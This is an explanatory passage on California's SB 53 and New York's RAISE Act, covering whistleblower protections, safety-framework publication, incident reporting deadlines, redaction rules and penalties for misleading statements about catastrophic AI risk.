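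California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. When the evidence could help an attacker, reporting it to an official is safer than leaking it. But the protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety risks, so an engineer or economist who finds something troubling may have to rely on more general laws.

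The law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The public cannot read the incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It has no whistleblower section.

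California's SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and New York allows similar redactions. Both laws therefore allow redactions for commercial as well as protective reasons. In California, the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then compare the two versions, as METR did with the August report. But the law requires only the company to keep a copy, and five years is short compared with the tobacco cases, in which some of the most damaging memos were more than thirty years old when they came out.

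SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Neither law would require a company to disclose a finding that its chatbot was making teenagers lonelier or putting many people out of work.
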